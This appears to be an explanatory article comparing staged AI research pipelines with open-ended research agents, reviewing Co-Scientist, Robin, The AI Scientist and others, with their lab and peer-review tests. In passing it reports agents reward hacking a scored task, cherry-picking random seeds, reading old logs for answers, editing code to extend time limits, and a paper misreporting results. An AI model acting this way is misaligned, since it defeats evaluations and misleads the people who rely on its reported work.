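# Staged automated-scientist pipelines versus open-ended autonomous research agents

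## Two ways to build an AI system that does research

Automated research systems carry out some or all of the work of a scientific study: reading the literature, forming a hypothesis, running experiments, analysing the results and writing them up. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) traces the idea to expert systems of the 1960s and counts Adam, a laboratory robot that King's own group built to study yeast genes, as the first machine to find new scientific knowledge by forming hypotheses and testing them physically. Most recent systems rely on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can write prose and computer code on request. Their designers must decide how much of the research procedure to specify in advance. Some fix the order of the steps and use the model to carry out each one, while others give the model a goal and some tools and let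 it choose the procedure.

### From model calls to research agents

The smallest unit in either design is the model call, which is one request to a language model and its reply. A call can suggest a hypothesis or draft a paragraph, but it cannot run an experiment, and nothing carries over to the next call unless another program stores the reply and sends it back. This program, called the scaffold or harness, also supplies the prompts, connects the model to tools such as web search or a computer terminal, stores earlier results and contains the rules for what happens next.

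A coding agent is a model inside a simple scaffold. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. The loop continues until the model marks the job as finished or the run reaches a limit on time or money. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are general-purpose coding agents that researchers now use to run studies.

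Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for software developers, distinguishes workflows from agents, and the same distinction separates the two research designs. In a workflow, code written in advance determines the order of model calls. In an agent, the model directs its own process and tool use. A staged pipeline is a research workflow whose designers fix the order of the steps and use model calls or agents to carry out each one. An open-ended research agent is a model that receives a research goal and tools and chooses its own steps until it stops or runs out of budget. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where they behave more predictably, and agents for problems where nobody can foresee the number of steps. Agents cost more, and their errors can compound.

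The term "autonomous research agent" can cover both kinds of system. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of systems that mostly do computational research, applies it to any language-model system that selects its own next action within at least one stage of the work. Many staged pipelines meet this definition.

### Three decisions inside "autonomy"

Part of the trouble is that "autonomy" covers at least three decisions: who chooses the question, who chooses each next step, and who judges the result. People can keep any one of these and delegate the others. For this reason, *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that run physical experiments, treats autonomy as a profile of responsibilities. It also considers who handles execution and recovery when laboratory equipment fails.

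Three well-known systems differ considerably. Google's Co-Scientist uses several agents to propose and rank biomedical hypotheses. The AI Scientist, described in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), produces complete machine-learning papers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports on nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that worked in parallel on the AI safety problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher.

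| System | Who chooses the question | Who chooses the next step | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | Scientists set the research goal; the system proposes hypotheses | Designers set up a process of generating, debating, ranking and refining | Agents rank the hypotheses; scientists assess and test them |
| The AI Scientist | A user names a subfield; the system proposes ideas within it | Designers fix four phases; one version searches freely among experiments | An automated reviewer scores each paper; for a workshop trial, the developers filtered the outputs and outside reviewers graded three papers |
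| Anthropic's automated researchers | People set the problem and suggested a vague starting direction to each agent | The agents | A scoring program that people wrote; people also inspected the methods |

People have delegated the choice of research question less than any other decision. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, points out that scientists or users set the goal or the field in the demonstrations of both Co-Scientist and The AI Scientist. Fujimura's own system gives a coding agent only a sentence or two about the area and lets it write and select the question, but those sentences still seem to have strongly influenced its choices. When the instructions named computer science as the field, the agent mostly chose studies of computer systems and AI tools. After Fujimura removed the field and added a hint about societal problems and open data, 14 of the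 next 15 candidate questions concerned societal problems. Other parts of the instructions also changed during these development runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### One failed experiment, two designs

The difference between the designs is easiest to see when an experiment fails. Suppose a system tests whether a small language model learns better when its training examples run from easy to hard than when they come in random order. It trains one copy of the model on each ordering and compares their accuracy. The random-order run finishes normally. Halfway through the easy-to-hard run, when the hard examples begin, the training error rises sharply and stays high, and the finished model does little better than chance.

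A staged pipeline might have taken this idea through a plan, some code, a brief trial run, full training, analysis and a write-up. The trial run showed no problem because it covered only easy examples. The pipeline's response to the breakdown depends on rules that its designers wrote before anyone had seen this failure. If the rules call for a retry, the scaffold reruns the same code, which probably fails again. If no rule covers the failure, the analysis stage receives one good number and one terrible one, and the model call at that stage may well return the conclusion that ordering examples by difficulty harms learning. A pipeline that keeps only high-scoring ideas would drop the hypothesis.

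In both outcomes, a failed run is mistaken for a negative result. Xu and colleagues insist that laboratory records distinguish the two, because a negative result is valid only if the preparation and the measurement worked, and a failed execution may leave the intended result undefined. Here the hypothesis was never properly tested. A designer who foresaw the problem could add a stage to check for it, and good pipelines contain many such checks, but they cover only the failures that somebody anticipated.

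An open-ended agent can instead read the training log and find that the gradients, the corrections that training makes to the model at each step, became enormous when training switched to the hard examples. It suspects the learning rate, the setting that scales those corrections. So it reruns a short stretch around the switch at a lower rate, which takes minutes, and starts another full run only if the short one stays stable. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of Anthropic's experiment, that a fixed workflow in their development runs sent ideas to full training without testing their premises, whereas agents without one first tested the premise using little compute. They also argue that an agent can save an idea by reading the logs and fixing exploding gradients, where a search procedure that uses only the final score might abandon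 that line of research.

The same freedom lets the agent make mistakes that the pipeline's rules would have blocked. It may lower the learning rate for only the easy-to-hard run and compare that with a random-order run at the old rate, so the difference it reports comes from the learning rate. It may also repeat the run with many random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training, and keep only the run that happened to score best. Wen and colleagues caught an agent doing this repeatedly, using the best model from each round to train the next generation. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using coding agents in mathematics and machine learning, warns that an agent can also pursue an unproductive direction for too long, especially when the research plan lacks detail.

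### Mixed designs, and what a long pipeline proves

Few systems are purely staged or purely open-ended, because a fixed sequence of stages can have an agent working freely within each one. The AI Scientist, for example, has two versions. One carries out an experiment plan in linear order, starting from code that people supplied. For the other, Lu and colleagues fixed four experimental stages: a preliminary investigation, the tuning of settings, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove parts of a method to see which of them matter. Within each stage, the system runs a tree search, writing and testing many variants of the code, and the best variant becomes the starting point for the next stage.

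*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes Albert, a test system at the British research funder ARIA that also combines the two approaches. Albert has a fixed cycle of roles. A Theorist proposes hypotheses, a Director picks one to test, and a Technician runs the experiment, until the Director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. The models in these roles still decide what to propose, what to test and when to stop. Rowstron and Chadha separated the roles so that, when Albert fails, they can often tell whether the hypotheses, the choice of experiment or the execution was at fault. A single free-running agent lacks this advantage.

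Models can behave very differently within the same fixed frame. In one condition of a simulated alloy-design task, Rowstron and Chadha let the models write their own analysis code. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote a large recovery program that timed out, so it rewrote the program as a much smaller one and submitted its answer after 21 experiments. Google's Gemini 3.1 averaged about 159 experiments in this condition, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Gemini found the best materials on average, but at a far higher price.

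Fujimura's system combines the two approaches the other way around. The coding agent runs the study as it sees fit, but it must get a critique from a different model before it settles on a question, and a reviewing agent reruns the study before the final revision. Calling any of these systems "autonomous" or "staged" tells a reader little unless the label is tied to specific decisions. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that autonomy is better described task by task. It rates the use of AI in the language model developers' own work on a five-level scale, with experimentation and deployment at level 4 and the design of model architectures and learning algorithms at level 2.

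A system also doesn't gain scientific autonomy by covering more stages of research. A pipeline can run from idea to finished manuscript while people still decide whether its results are true. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey that rates systems from 0 to 4, puts both Co-Scientist and The AI Scientist at level 2, where AI executes and humans verify. Ding and colleagues put The AI Scientist at level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. These ratings conflict less than they seem to, because *AutoResearch AI* grades systems by who has the authority to accept a result, while Ding and colleagues grade them by whether results feed back into the next step. Results do feed back in The AI Scientist, though an internal score drives the loop. The levels are also unreliable, since when a second person recoded ten of the systems from their abstracts, the two coders agreed on the autonomy level only half the time.

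### What makes a discovery credible

It is more useful to judge the result. A discovery from one of these systems is credible if it is new, a check outside the system supports it, and the human and machine contributions to it are documented. A trivial finding can meet these conditions, so they don't establish importance.

Current practice falls short on all three counts. Of the 24 working systems whose publications Ding and colleagues examined, 20 released their code, but only nine reported any method for checking novelty, and only nine released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Eight did not disclose how they selected the results they showed, which matters a great deal when a system can produce hundreds of attempts and people publish the best. Outside checks were rarest within the research loop. Nine systems fed results back into their next step, but an outside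 measurement demonstrably steered the work in only one, CAMEO, a materials-science platform from 2020 that predates language-model agents.

Adding a second model to criticise the first does not fill this gap. Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* that critique can improve a paper without verifying it. A reviewing model may flag a claim that looks unsupported, but only data, code, a formal proof or an experimental outcome can show whether the experiment ran correctly. They conclude that a paper should claim only what the strongest check available to the system can support, and that check varies by field.

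The available checks establish different things. A laboratory test shows whether a predicted effect occurs in the material or organism tested. In peer review, specialists judge the paper, usually without rerunning the work; in artifact-aware review, they also have the code, logs and data. A correct proof settles a mathematical question, and an automatic score comes close to settling some computational problems. A direct comparison of two systems on the same task shows which does better, though both may be wrong. When a question is open and has no agreed answer, expert grading is often the only check available.

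Automatic scoring takes the least effort of these checks, and it suits agents well. Wen and colleagues call a problem outcome-gradable when a program can measure success without judging how the system achieved it. An agent can hill-climb on such a problem by making repeated changes and keeping those that raise the score. But it can also reward hack, raising the score in a way that defeats its purpose. On a mathematics task, one of the automated researchers noticed that whichever answer came up most often for a problem tended to be right. It then bypassed the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries.

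The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model makes many attempts, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. If the reward has a loophole, training can strengthen the habit of using it. A model can also exploit a loophole while working toward a goal, with no further training. In early runs of Albert, some agents that could see the logs of previous attempts tried to read them for answers. Rowstron and Chadha do not regard this as cheating in any moral sense, because old logs are useful evidence to anyone trying to solve a problem. They still isolated the runs from one another, because an answer from an old log would not have shown whether Albert could discover the rules for itself.

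## Laboratory tests of hypotheses from staged systems

A laboratory experiment is harder to game than an automatic score, because its outcome depends on cells or molecules that no language model controls. In May 2026 *Nature* published papers on two staged systems whose hypotheses had been tested this way, Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin. FutureHouse is a San Francisco organisation that aims to automate scientific discovery, and its researchers later built the longer-running Kosmos. Both groups had described much of the work in preprints a year earlier. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the publisher's summary of the two papers, both teams intend their systems to assist researchers, with a scientist always in the loop. *Nature*'s accompanying editorial was titled "Why AI cannot do good science without humans". The experiments partly support that title,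 since people chose which ideas to test, did all the bench work and in one case changed the test the system had asked for.

### How Co-Scientist works

A scientist starts a run by describing a research goal in ordinary language. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes goals ranging from a simple statement to a long document with hundreds of papers attached. The system turns the goal into a configuration that lists the scientist's preferences and constraints, along with the criteria for judging hypotheses. By default, a hypothesis must fit the goal, contain no obvious flaw, go beyond the existing literature, be testable by experiment and pass a safety check.

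A supervisor agent then places jobs in a queue and assigns them to six kinds of specialised agent, which all run on Google's Gemini 2.0 model with different instructions. The generation agent searches the web for relevant papers and drafts hypotheses from them. It also simulates debates among experts, with the model generating every expert's arguments, and looks for chains of intermediate assumptions that would lead to a discovery if each one proved true. The proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are so the system can remove duplicates and keep a varied set.

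The reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It first does a quick review without web search to discard ideas that are plainly wrong or already known, then fully reviews the rest against the literature. Its deepest check breaks a hypothesis into assumptions and sub-assumptions and assesses each one separately. A false assumption does not automatically rule out the hypothesis, because the agent also considers whether the hypothesis depends on it.

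Next, the ranking agent runs a tournament among the hypotheses. The evolution agent simplifies the leading hypotheses, combines them or fills gaps in their reasoning. Each revision enters the tournament as a new competitor instead of replacing the original, so a bad revision cannot damage a good idea. Finally, the meta-review agent looks for patterns across all the reviews and debates. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a search for drugs against amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system. If a tenth of the reviews fail to notice that a drug cannot pass from the blood into the brain, the meta-review agent can tell the reflection agent to check for this every time. The system adds this advice to the agents' prompts for the next round, so no training is needed.

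The cycle repeats until the supervisor determines that the run is complete. The scientist then receives an overview of the leading hypotheses with suggested experiments. Scientists can also review ideas or enter their own in the tournament during the run.

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes the supervisor as a freeform planner. The supervisor does have more latitude than a script that calls the same agents in the same order. For example, it tracks whether new or revised ideas are doing better and shifts computing effort accordingly. But it still works within a cycle its designers fixed, and mostly decides how much of each step to do.

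### The tournament

The ranking agent scores hypotheses with Elo ratings, the system chess organisations use to rank players. Every new hypothesis starts at 1200. In each match, the agent compares two hypotheses for novelty, correctness and testability and picks a winner. It decides matches between top-ranked hypotheses through a simulated debate of several turns, and uses a single comparison for lower-ranked ones to save computing time.

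Before a match between hypotheses A and B, with ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

If draws are impossible, this is the probability that A wins. After the match, the new rating of A is

R_A(new) = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A),

where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one match can move a rating.

Suppose a new idea rated 1200 is matched against one rated 1400. The 200-point gap makes the power of ten 10^0.5, or about 3.16, so the newcomer's expected score is 1 / 4.16, or about 0.24. If the newcomer wins and K is 32, an illustrative value, it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and moves to 1224, while its opponent drops to 1376. If the favourite had won, it would have gained only about 8 points, and the newcomer would have lost the same number. Upsets therefore move ratings most, and a strong new idea can climb within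 a few matches. The ranking agent speeds this up by prioritising newcomers and leaders when it arranges matches. It also tends to pair similar ideas.

The system's Elo ratings reflect the preferences of a judge that is itself a language model. To test whether higher-rated answers are more likely to be correct, Gottweis and colleagues ran the system on GPQA diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. They were, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions. This is useful evidence, but each of those questions has one correct answer that experts already know. A new hypothesis about liver disease has no known answer to check against, and a judge might rate it highly for a confidently stated mechanism and a tidy experimental plan. Gottweis and colleagues warn that the rating may favour attributes unrelated to accuracy or to what scientists want. Across 203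 research goals, ratings rose steadily as the system used more computing time, which shows that its output improved by its own judge's standards.

Gottweis and colleagues also compared Co-Scientist with experts and with plain models. Seven biomedical researchers wrote 15 difficult research goals and gave their own best guesses at the answers. Co-Scientist's ideas eventually earned higher ratings than those guesses and the answers of five other models, but the ratings came from its own tournament. Two of the plain models, OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, were competitive while using far less computing time. When Co-Scientist refined the experts' guesses, the results were eventually rated higher than its unaided ideas, a preliminary finding that favours collaboration.

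The researchers who wrote 11 of the goals ranked Co-Scientist's output against the outputs of three plain models. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), but random ranking would have given 2.5. The researchers also gave it the highest marks for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). With 11 goals, these results are weak evidence that the elaborate scaffold produces better hypotheses than one call to a good model.

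### Leukaemia drugs

The three biomedical tests offered stronger evidence because laboratory experiments, rather than a model or an opinion, determined the outcome. In the first, Co-Scientist looked for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer.

This work grew out of a wider search of 2,300 approved drugs and 33 types of cancer. Gottweis and colleagues kept only the drug-cancer pairs that scored at least 4 out of 5 in the system's own review and at least 0.99 on a measure from the Cancer Dependency Map, a database that estimates which genes cancer cells need to survive. Six oncologists and haematologists from one institution then graded 78 of the resulting proposals, which were written as grant application summaries, and approved of most of them. Another expert had already removed the implausible proposals, which Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge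 may partly explain the good grades.

Oncologists chose five of the 30 top-ranked leukaemia candidates for laboratory testing, preferring drugs that act on several disease pathways at once. Researchers exposed leukaemia cells to a range of doses and measured how many survived. Three of the five drugs, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, reduced survival. Binimetinib was very potent, with an IC50 (the concentration that halves the measured activity) as low as 7 nanomolar. Binimetinib and pacritinib were unsurprising choices, because binimetinib is a melanoma drug that blocks a growth signal common in cancers, and pacritinib blocks two proteins that help leukaemia cells grow. Gottweis and colleagues did not claim that this group of drugs was novel, and they had allowed drugs with earlier evidence.

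They then asked the system for candidates with no earlier evidence against this leukaemia, this time without the database scores or expert feedback. Experts chose the three highest-ranked candidates for which they knew of no laboratory or clinical data: nanvuranlat, KIRA6 and leflunomide. Only KIRA6 inhibited the cells. Its IC50 was 13 nanomolar in one leukaemia cell line but 517 and 817 in two others, so the least sensitive line needed more than sixty times the dose of the most sensitive. Other researchers had already studied IRE1α, the protein that KIRA6 blocks, as a target in this leukaemia, and Co-Scientist's own review rated the idea only moderately novel. The *Nature* paper adds combination therapies, which also showed promise in cell lines.

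### Targets for liver fibrosis

Liver fibrosis is a build-up of scar tissue. Injury activates cells called myofibroblasts, which produce too much collagen, and a signalling protein called TGFβ drives the process. Gary Peltz, of Stanford University, asked Co-Scientist how epigenetic changes, which alter gene activity without altering the DNA sequence, might contribute. In PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, Peltz says the results came from a single, carefully prepared prompt that specified this area and the experimental method. Experts then selected three of fifteen top-ranked hypotheses. These targeted histone deacetylases (enzymes that make cells pack their DNA more tightly), DNMT1 (an enzyme that attaches chemical marks to DNA), and BRD4 (a protein that helps cells read their genes).

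To test them, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, grew organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue, from human stem cells engineered so that any cell producing collagen would glow. On day 13 they added TGFβ, alone or with a drug, then tracked the glow over days and used a stain to check whether the drug was killing cells. Untreated organoids provided the healthy baseline, and drugs the group already knew to block fibrosis served as positive controls.

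Three BRD4 inhibitors and vorinostat, a cancer drug that inhibits histone deacetylases, reduced fibrosis at doses that did not harm the cells. The DNMT1 inhibitor did not reduce fibrosis and was toxic. Guan and colleagues also measured how TGFβ changed DNA packing around 636 genes. Vorinostat cut the number of these changes by 91% and a BRD4 inhibitor by 43%, while a drug that directly blocks the TGFβ receptor prevented all of them.

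Unusually, this study compared the AI's choices with a human's. Peltz had picked two other epigenetic targets, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4, from the literature, and drugs against them had no effect. Two of the three AI-suggested targets worked. If two successes fell at random among the five targets, both would be in the AI's group of three 30% of the time. The result favours Co-Scientist but doesn't rule out luck, and two choices by one scientist are too few to judge experts in general.

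ArnoldIT's blog post *Google AI* (2025) relays an objection by the writer David Gerard that researchers had already studied the drugs for liver fibrosis. Guan and colleagues write that nobody had considered vorinostat as a treatment for the condition, but they also cite earlier evidence, which they describe as very limited, that it suppressed the scar-forming cells in culture and reduced fibrosis in rodents. By their account, then, Co-Scientist picked out a neglected lead rather than a new idea, and the organoid study added useful evidence from human tissue.

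Gottweis and colleagues call the laboratory validations external and independent. Stanford researchers ran the liver experiments, but Google employees helped analyse the data and co-wrote the paper, so this test was not fully independent of the team that built the system.

### The antibiotic-resistance test

In the best-known of the three tests, José Penadés and Tiago Costa, microbiologists at Imperial College London, gave the system a question whose answer they already had but had not yet published. The test involved no new experiment. In Imperial's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Penadés recalls that the team chose questions it had already explored in its own laboratory.

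Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. Capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or cf-PICIs, are stretches of bacterial DNA that use phages to move between cells, and they can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* explains that they encode phage heads but no tails. The puzzle was why identical islands nevertheless appear in species as different as *Escherichia coli* and *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. Penadés and Costa had found that the islands use tails from several different phages, which gives them access to more species.

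Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist a one-page document with some background and two research papers, one on the discovery of cf-PICIs and one on a method for finding such elements in bacterial genomes. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) describes the input slightly differently, as Costa's research question, introduction and list of references. After two days the system returned five ranked explanations. The top-ranked explanation was that cf-PICI heads interact with a wide range of phage tails. Others concerned how cf-PICIs insert themselves into new genomes, or whether they travel without a phage. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (2025), Gottweis, Penades and colleagues assessed all five and report that some opened new lines of work in their laboratories.

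Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* compares those two days with the decade, or most of it, that the Imperial team needed. The comparison makes the system look better than it should, because the laboratory spent much of that time on experiments that established the answer, which Co-Scientist only proposed. Co-Scientist also drew on literature produced during those years, as Gottweis and colleagues point out in the preprint.

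The literature given to Co-Scientist may have already contained part of the answer. According to a *New Scientist* passage reproduced by the online commenter noggin scratcher, it included a 2023 paper by Penadés's team describing how this family of genetic elements "steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". The team then believed that an island could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, but later discovered that islands also pick up loose tails outside cells. The magazine suggested that Co-Scientist may have reached the right answer because it missed the apparent limitation that had held the humans back. Penadés accepted part of the criticism and replied that everything had already appeared in print, "but in different bits", which the system had put together.

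The unpublished result was not available to the system, and Horizons adds that a pending patent had kept it confidential, so the system is unlikely to have simply copied the final answer. But once a model has read that these islands steal tails, it is a short step to suggest that they steal them from many kinds of phage. That suggestion is also broader than the finding about loose tails, which was what had surprised the laboratory. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that she was not surprised to see an AI combine existing information into new knowledge, and she called the Google study "more of a showcase paper". One question, chosen by people who knew the answer, cannot show how often the system's top-ranked idea would be right on open questions.

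### Robin and macular degeneration

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also analyses the experimental data and uses the results to propose the next candidates, steps that Co-Scientist's preprint leaves to people. Robin starts with only the name of a disease, writes general questions about it, and sends them to Crow, an agent that searches the literature and writes short summaries. Robin uses the answers to list ten mechanisms that might cause the disease. Crow reports on a laboratory test for each mechanism, and a language model compares the reports in pairs to choose the best test. Robin then proposes 30 drugs to try in that test. Falcon, an agent for longer literature reviews, evaluates each drug, and a second round of paired comparisons ranks them.

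Ghareeb and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry-Luce model instead of Elo ratings. It gives each candidate i a strength s_i and sets the probability that i beats j at s_i / (s_i + s_j). If s_i equals 10^(R_i/400), where R_i is the candidate's Elo rating, this probability equals Elo's expected score. Elo updates ratings after each match, so the order of matches affects them, while Robin estimates all the strengths together after the matches are over. Robin samples 300 of the 435 possible pairs of 30 drugs.

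Another model wrote the judge's prompt by distilling a set of comparisons made by human experts. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten candidates were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice the number expected by chance. When shown the same pair again, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time and the experts only 61%. The judge could be consistent and still be wrong, but the experts' low figure suggests that their rankings are an unreliable standard too.

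Ghareeb and colleagues first built Robin as an agent that could call its tools in any order. It called them in the same order almost every time, so they rewrote it as a fixed script, which was more stable and easier to use.

The researchers applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. After reviewing 151 papers, Robin proposed helping the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina, engulf and digest more debris, a process called phagocytosis. It drew on about 400 papers to suggest drugs. The researchers tested the top five candidates on a line of human retinal cells, with drug-free solvent as the control. They treated the cells for an hour, added beads that glow only inside a cell's acidic digestive compartment, and measured the glow of individual cells three hours later. Robin had specified fragments of photoreceptors, the debris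 that these cells clear in the eye, but the team used beads because they were available.

The scientists then uploaded the data with a prompt that named the type of analysis. Finch, Robin's data-analysis agent, writes and runs code in a notebook. Its results can vary between runs because the analysis involves judgement calls, such as which cells to exclude, so Robin can launch ten independent Finch runs and look for a consensus. Finch found that Y-27632, which inhibits an enzyme called ROCK, increased phagocytosis. Robin suggested measuring gene activity in the treated cells, and Finch found a threefold rise in *ABCA1*, a gene that helps cells to export fats. Robin also used the first results to propose a new set of drugs. The team tested ten of these, and the strongest was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

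The size of ripasudil's effect is in serious doubt. Finch calculated that it increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, whereas a human analysis of the same experiment gave 1.75-fold. The human analyst also subtracted the background signal from cells without beads, but Ghareeb and colleagues call that signal minimal, so it cannot account for the gap. For ripasudil, the two analyses agree only on the direction of the effect, although Clinical Laboratory International, a trade publication, reports that human analysts confirmed Finch's conclusions. The experiment also does not establish that ripasudil is better than Y-27632, because the team used ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need more doses and longer exposure.

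In FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) state that people carried out the physical experiments but that "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". This claim is too strong because people chose how many candidates to test, replaced the photoreceptor fragments with beads, set the doses from the literature and decided when a candidate was good enough to stop. Ghareeb and colleagues also report that Finch relies heavily on prompts that domain experts have refined.

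The preprint's claim of novelty is more careful. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for wet macular degeneration, a different form of the disease, and claim priority only for using them in the dry form to increase phagocytosis. When they investigated why Robin had picked Y-27632, they found that its literature search had returned a paper in which the drug improved phagocytosis in sluggish retinal cells from human donors. They also cite a 2021 paper by Mao and Finnemann whose title reports that blocking ROCK restores phagocytosis to retinal cells that lack a key receptor. Earlier work had therefore already shown the drug class's effect on the relevant cells, and Robin connected it to dry macular degeneration. Ghareeb and colleagues present this as a strength, arguing that useful drug ideas often go unnoticed in the literature for years.

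According to a 2026 update by Rodriques and colleagues, the *Nature* version extends the preprint with validation in primary human retinal cells, which come from human tissue rather than a long-established laboratory line. It also describes a second candidate, KL001, an experimental compound that affects the cells' daily rhythm. The researchers know of no earlier proposal to treat the disease this way.

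### What a cell or tissue assay can show

An assay of this kind tests only whether a substance, at a given dose, changes a measured property of these cells compared with a control. A positive result does not prove the system's explanation of the effect, since a drug may kill a leukaemia cell through a mechanism nobody had considered. A substance that shows no effect at one dose may still have one at another.

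Showing that a drug works as a treatment takes much more testing. A drug that kills leukaemia cells in a dish may kill healthy blood cells at the same concentration. It may also break down before it reaches the tumour, or fail because the surrounding tissue protects the cancer. Gottweis and colleagues list several of these obstacles and describe their leukaemia experiments as a preliminary check.

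Organoids resemble the body more closely because they contain several cell types in a realistic arrangement. But the liver organoids had no immune cells, which play an important part in many liver diseases. Guan and colleagues also added the drugs at the same time as TGFβ, so they tested whether a drug could prevent scarring as it began. Many patients already have scars when treatment starts. In Robin's case, nobody yet knows whether getting retinal cells to swallow more beads would preserve anyone's sight. None of these results comes from a clinical trial of the drug in its proposed new use.

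### Why expert selection complicates the credit

When experts choose which hypotheses to test, even a convincing assay does not show whether they or the pipeline deserve the credit. In the leukaemia experiment, oncologists picked five of 30 drugs, and three worked. If 18 of the 30 would have worked, five random picks would yield three successes on average, and the pipeline would deserve most of the credit. If only three would have worked, random picks would yield half a success on average, and the oncologists must have been very good at spotting the right ones. The published result fits both cases equally well. It also lacks a base rate, since many cancer drugs might slow leukaemia cells in a dish, however they were chosen.

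Robin's first round is somewhat cleaner because the team took the top five candidates from the system's ranking, but nobody tested candidates from the bottom of the list, so the experiment cannot show whether the ranking mattered. A fair trial would mix the system's highest-ranked and lowest-ranked ideas with ideas from experts working alone and from a single call to a plain model, and would hide the source of each idea from the people running the assay. Of these experiments, the liver study came closest to this design because it included two targets that Peltz chose.

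The experts may also contribute knowledge that the pipeline lacks. Gottweis and colleagues note that Co-Scientist draws mostly on open-access papers and has limited access to failed experiments, which scientists seldom publish. Experienced researchers often know about such failures and use them to decide what is worth trying. An oncologist who rejects a drug because of an unpublished failure has improved the result with information the system never had. Unless the team records which ideas the expert rejected and why, readers will credit that improvement to the software.

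## Peer review of papers written by staged systems

The AI Scientist runs all its experiments on a computer and ends each run with a finished paper, so its developers have tested it mainly through peer review. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built the system with university researchers in Canada and Britain and released the first version in 2024. In March 2026 *Nature* published Lu and colleagues' account of the system's two versions, including a trial in which one of three machine-written papers scored high enough for acceptance at a conference workshop.

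### From an archive of ideas to a reviewed paper

A run of The AI Scientist has four phases. In the first, a language model builds an archive of ideas within a subfield that a person has named. Given the ideas already in the archive, the model proposes another, with a title, an experimental plan and its own scores out of ten for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. Lu and colleagues found that separate runs often produced very similar ideas, although the archive should encourage variety.

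The system then checks each idea against Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers. It reads the top ten results for a query, with their abstracts, and can try new queries for up to ten rounds. It discards the idea if it finds a paper that overlaps heavily with it. Otherwise it labels the idea novel, which means only that a short search found no close match.

The two versions differ most in the second phase, the experiments. In version 1, people supply a working program, such as one that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. The system plans up to five experiments and runs them in order, using a coding assistant called Aider to change the program for each one. If the program crashes, Aider receives the error message and gets up to four more attempts. Each experiment has a two-hour limit, which the system sometimes tried to extend by editing the code. After each experiment, the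 system writes notes that guide the later experiments and the paper.

In the third phase, the system fills in a conference template section by section from its notes and plots, and searches for papers to cite in up to 20 rounds. In the last phase, the Automated Reviewer, a separate set of model calls, scores the paper and recommends acceptance or rejection.

Version 1, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turned 51 ideas about diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, into 37 complete papers for about $250. The Automated Reviewer gave them an average score of 2.97, where 4 is a borderline rejection. Lu and colleagues examined one of the better papers closely. Its main results matched the experimental logs, apart from correct rounding. But the paper described a rise in an error measure from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement" and named a graphics processor that the system had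 not used.

### Tree search in version 2

Version 2 writes its own starting program, so it needs no human template. It also replaces the single line of experiments with a tree. Each node is one complete attempt at an experiment, with a plan, code, results, plots and any feedback on them.

To create a node, a model writes a plan and code, and the system immediately runs the code. If the code crashes, the system labels the node buggy and stores the error message. If it runs, the system plots the results and has a vision-language model check the plots. The system also labels the node buggy if this model finds a missing legend or a misleading plot.

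The system next picks several nodes to extend in parallel. With a preset probability, it picks a buggy node and adds a child node to try to fix the fault. Otherwise it picks a working node and adds a child node to try to improve the experiment. A language model chooses among the working nodes based on their scores, the course of training and the quality of their plots. A bad change does less damage than in version 1, where every edit built on the one before, because the search can return to an earlier node and branch off in another direction.

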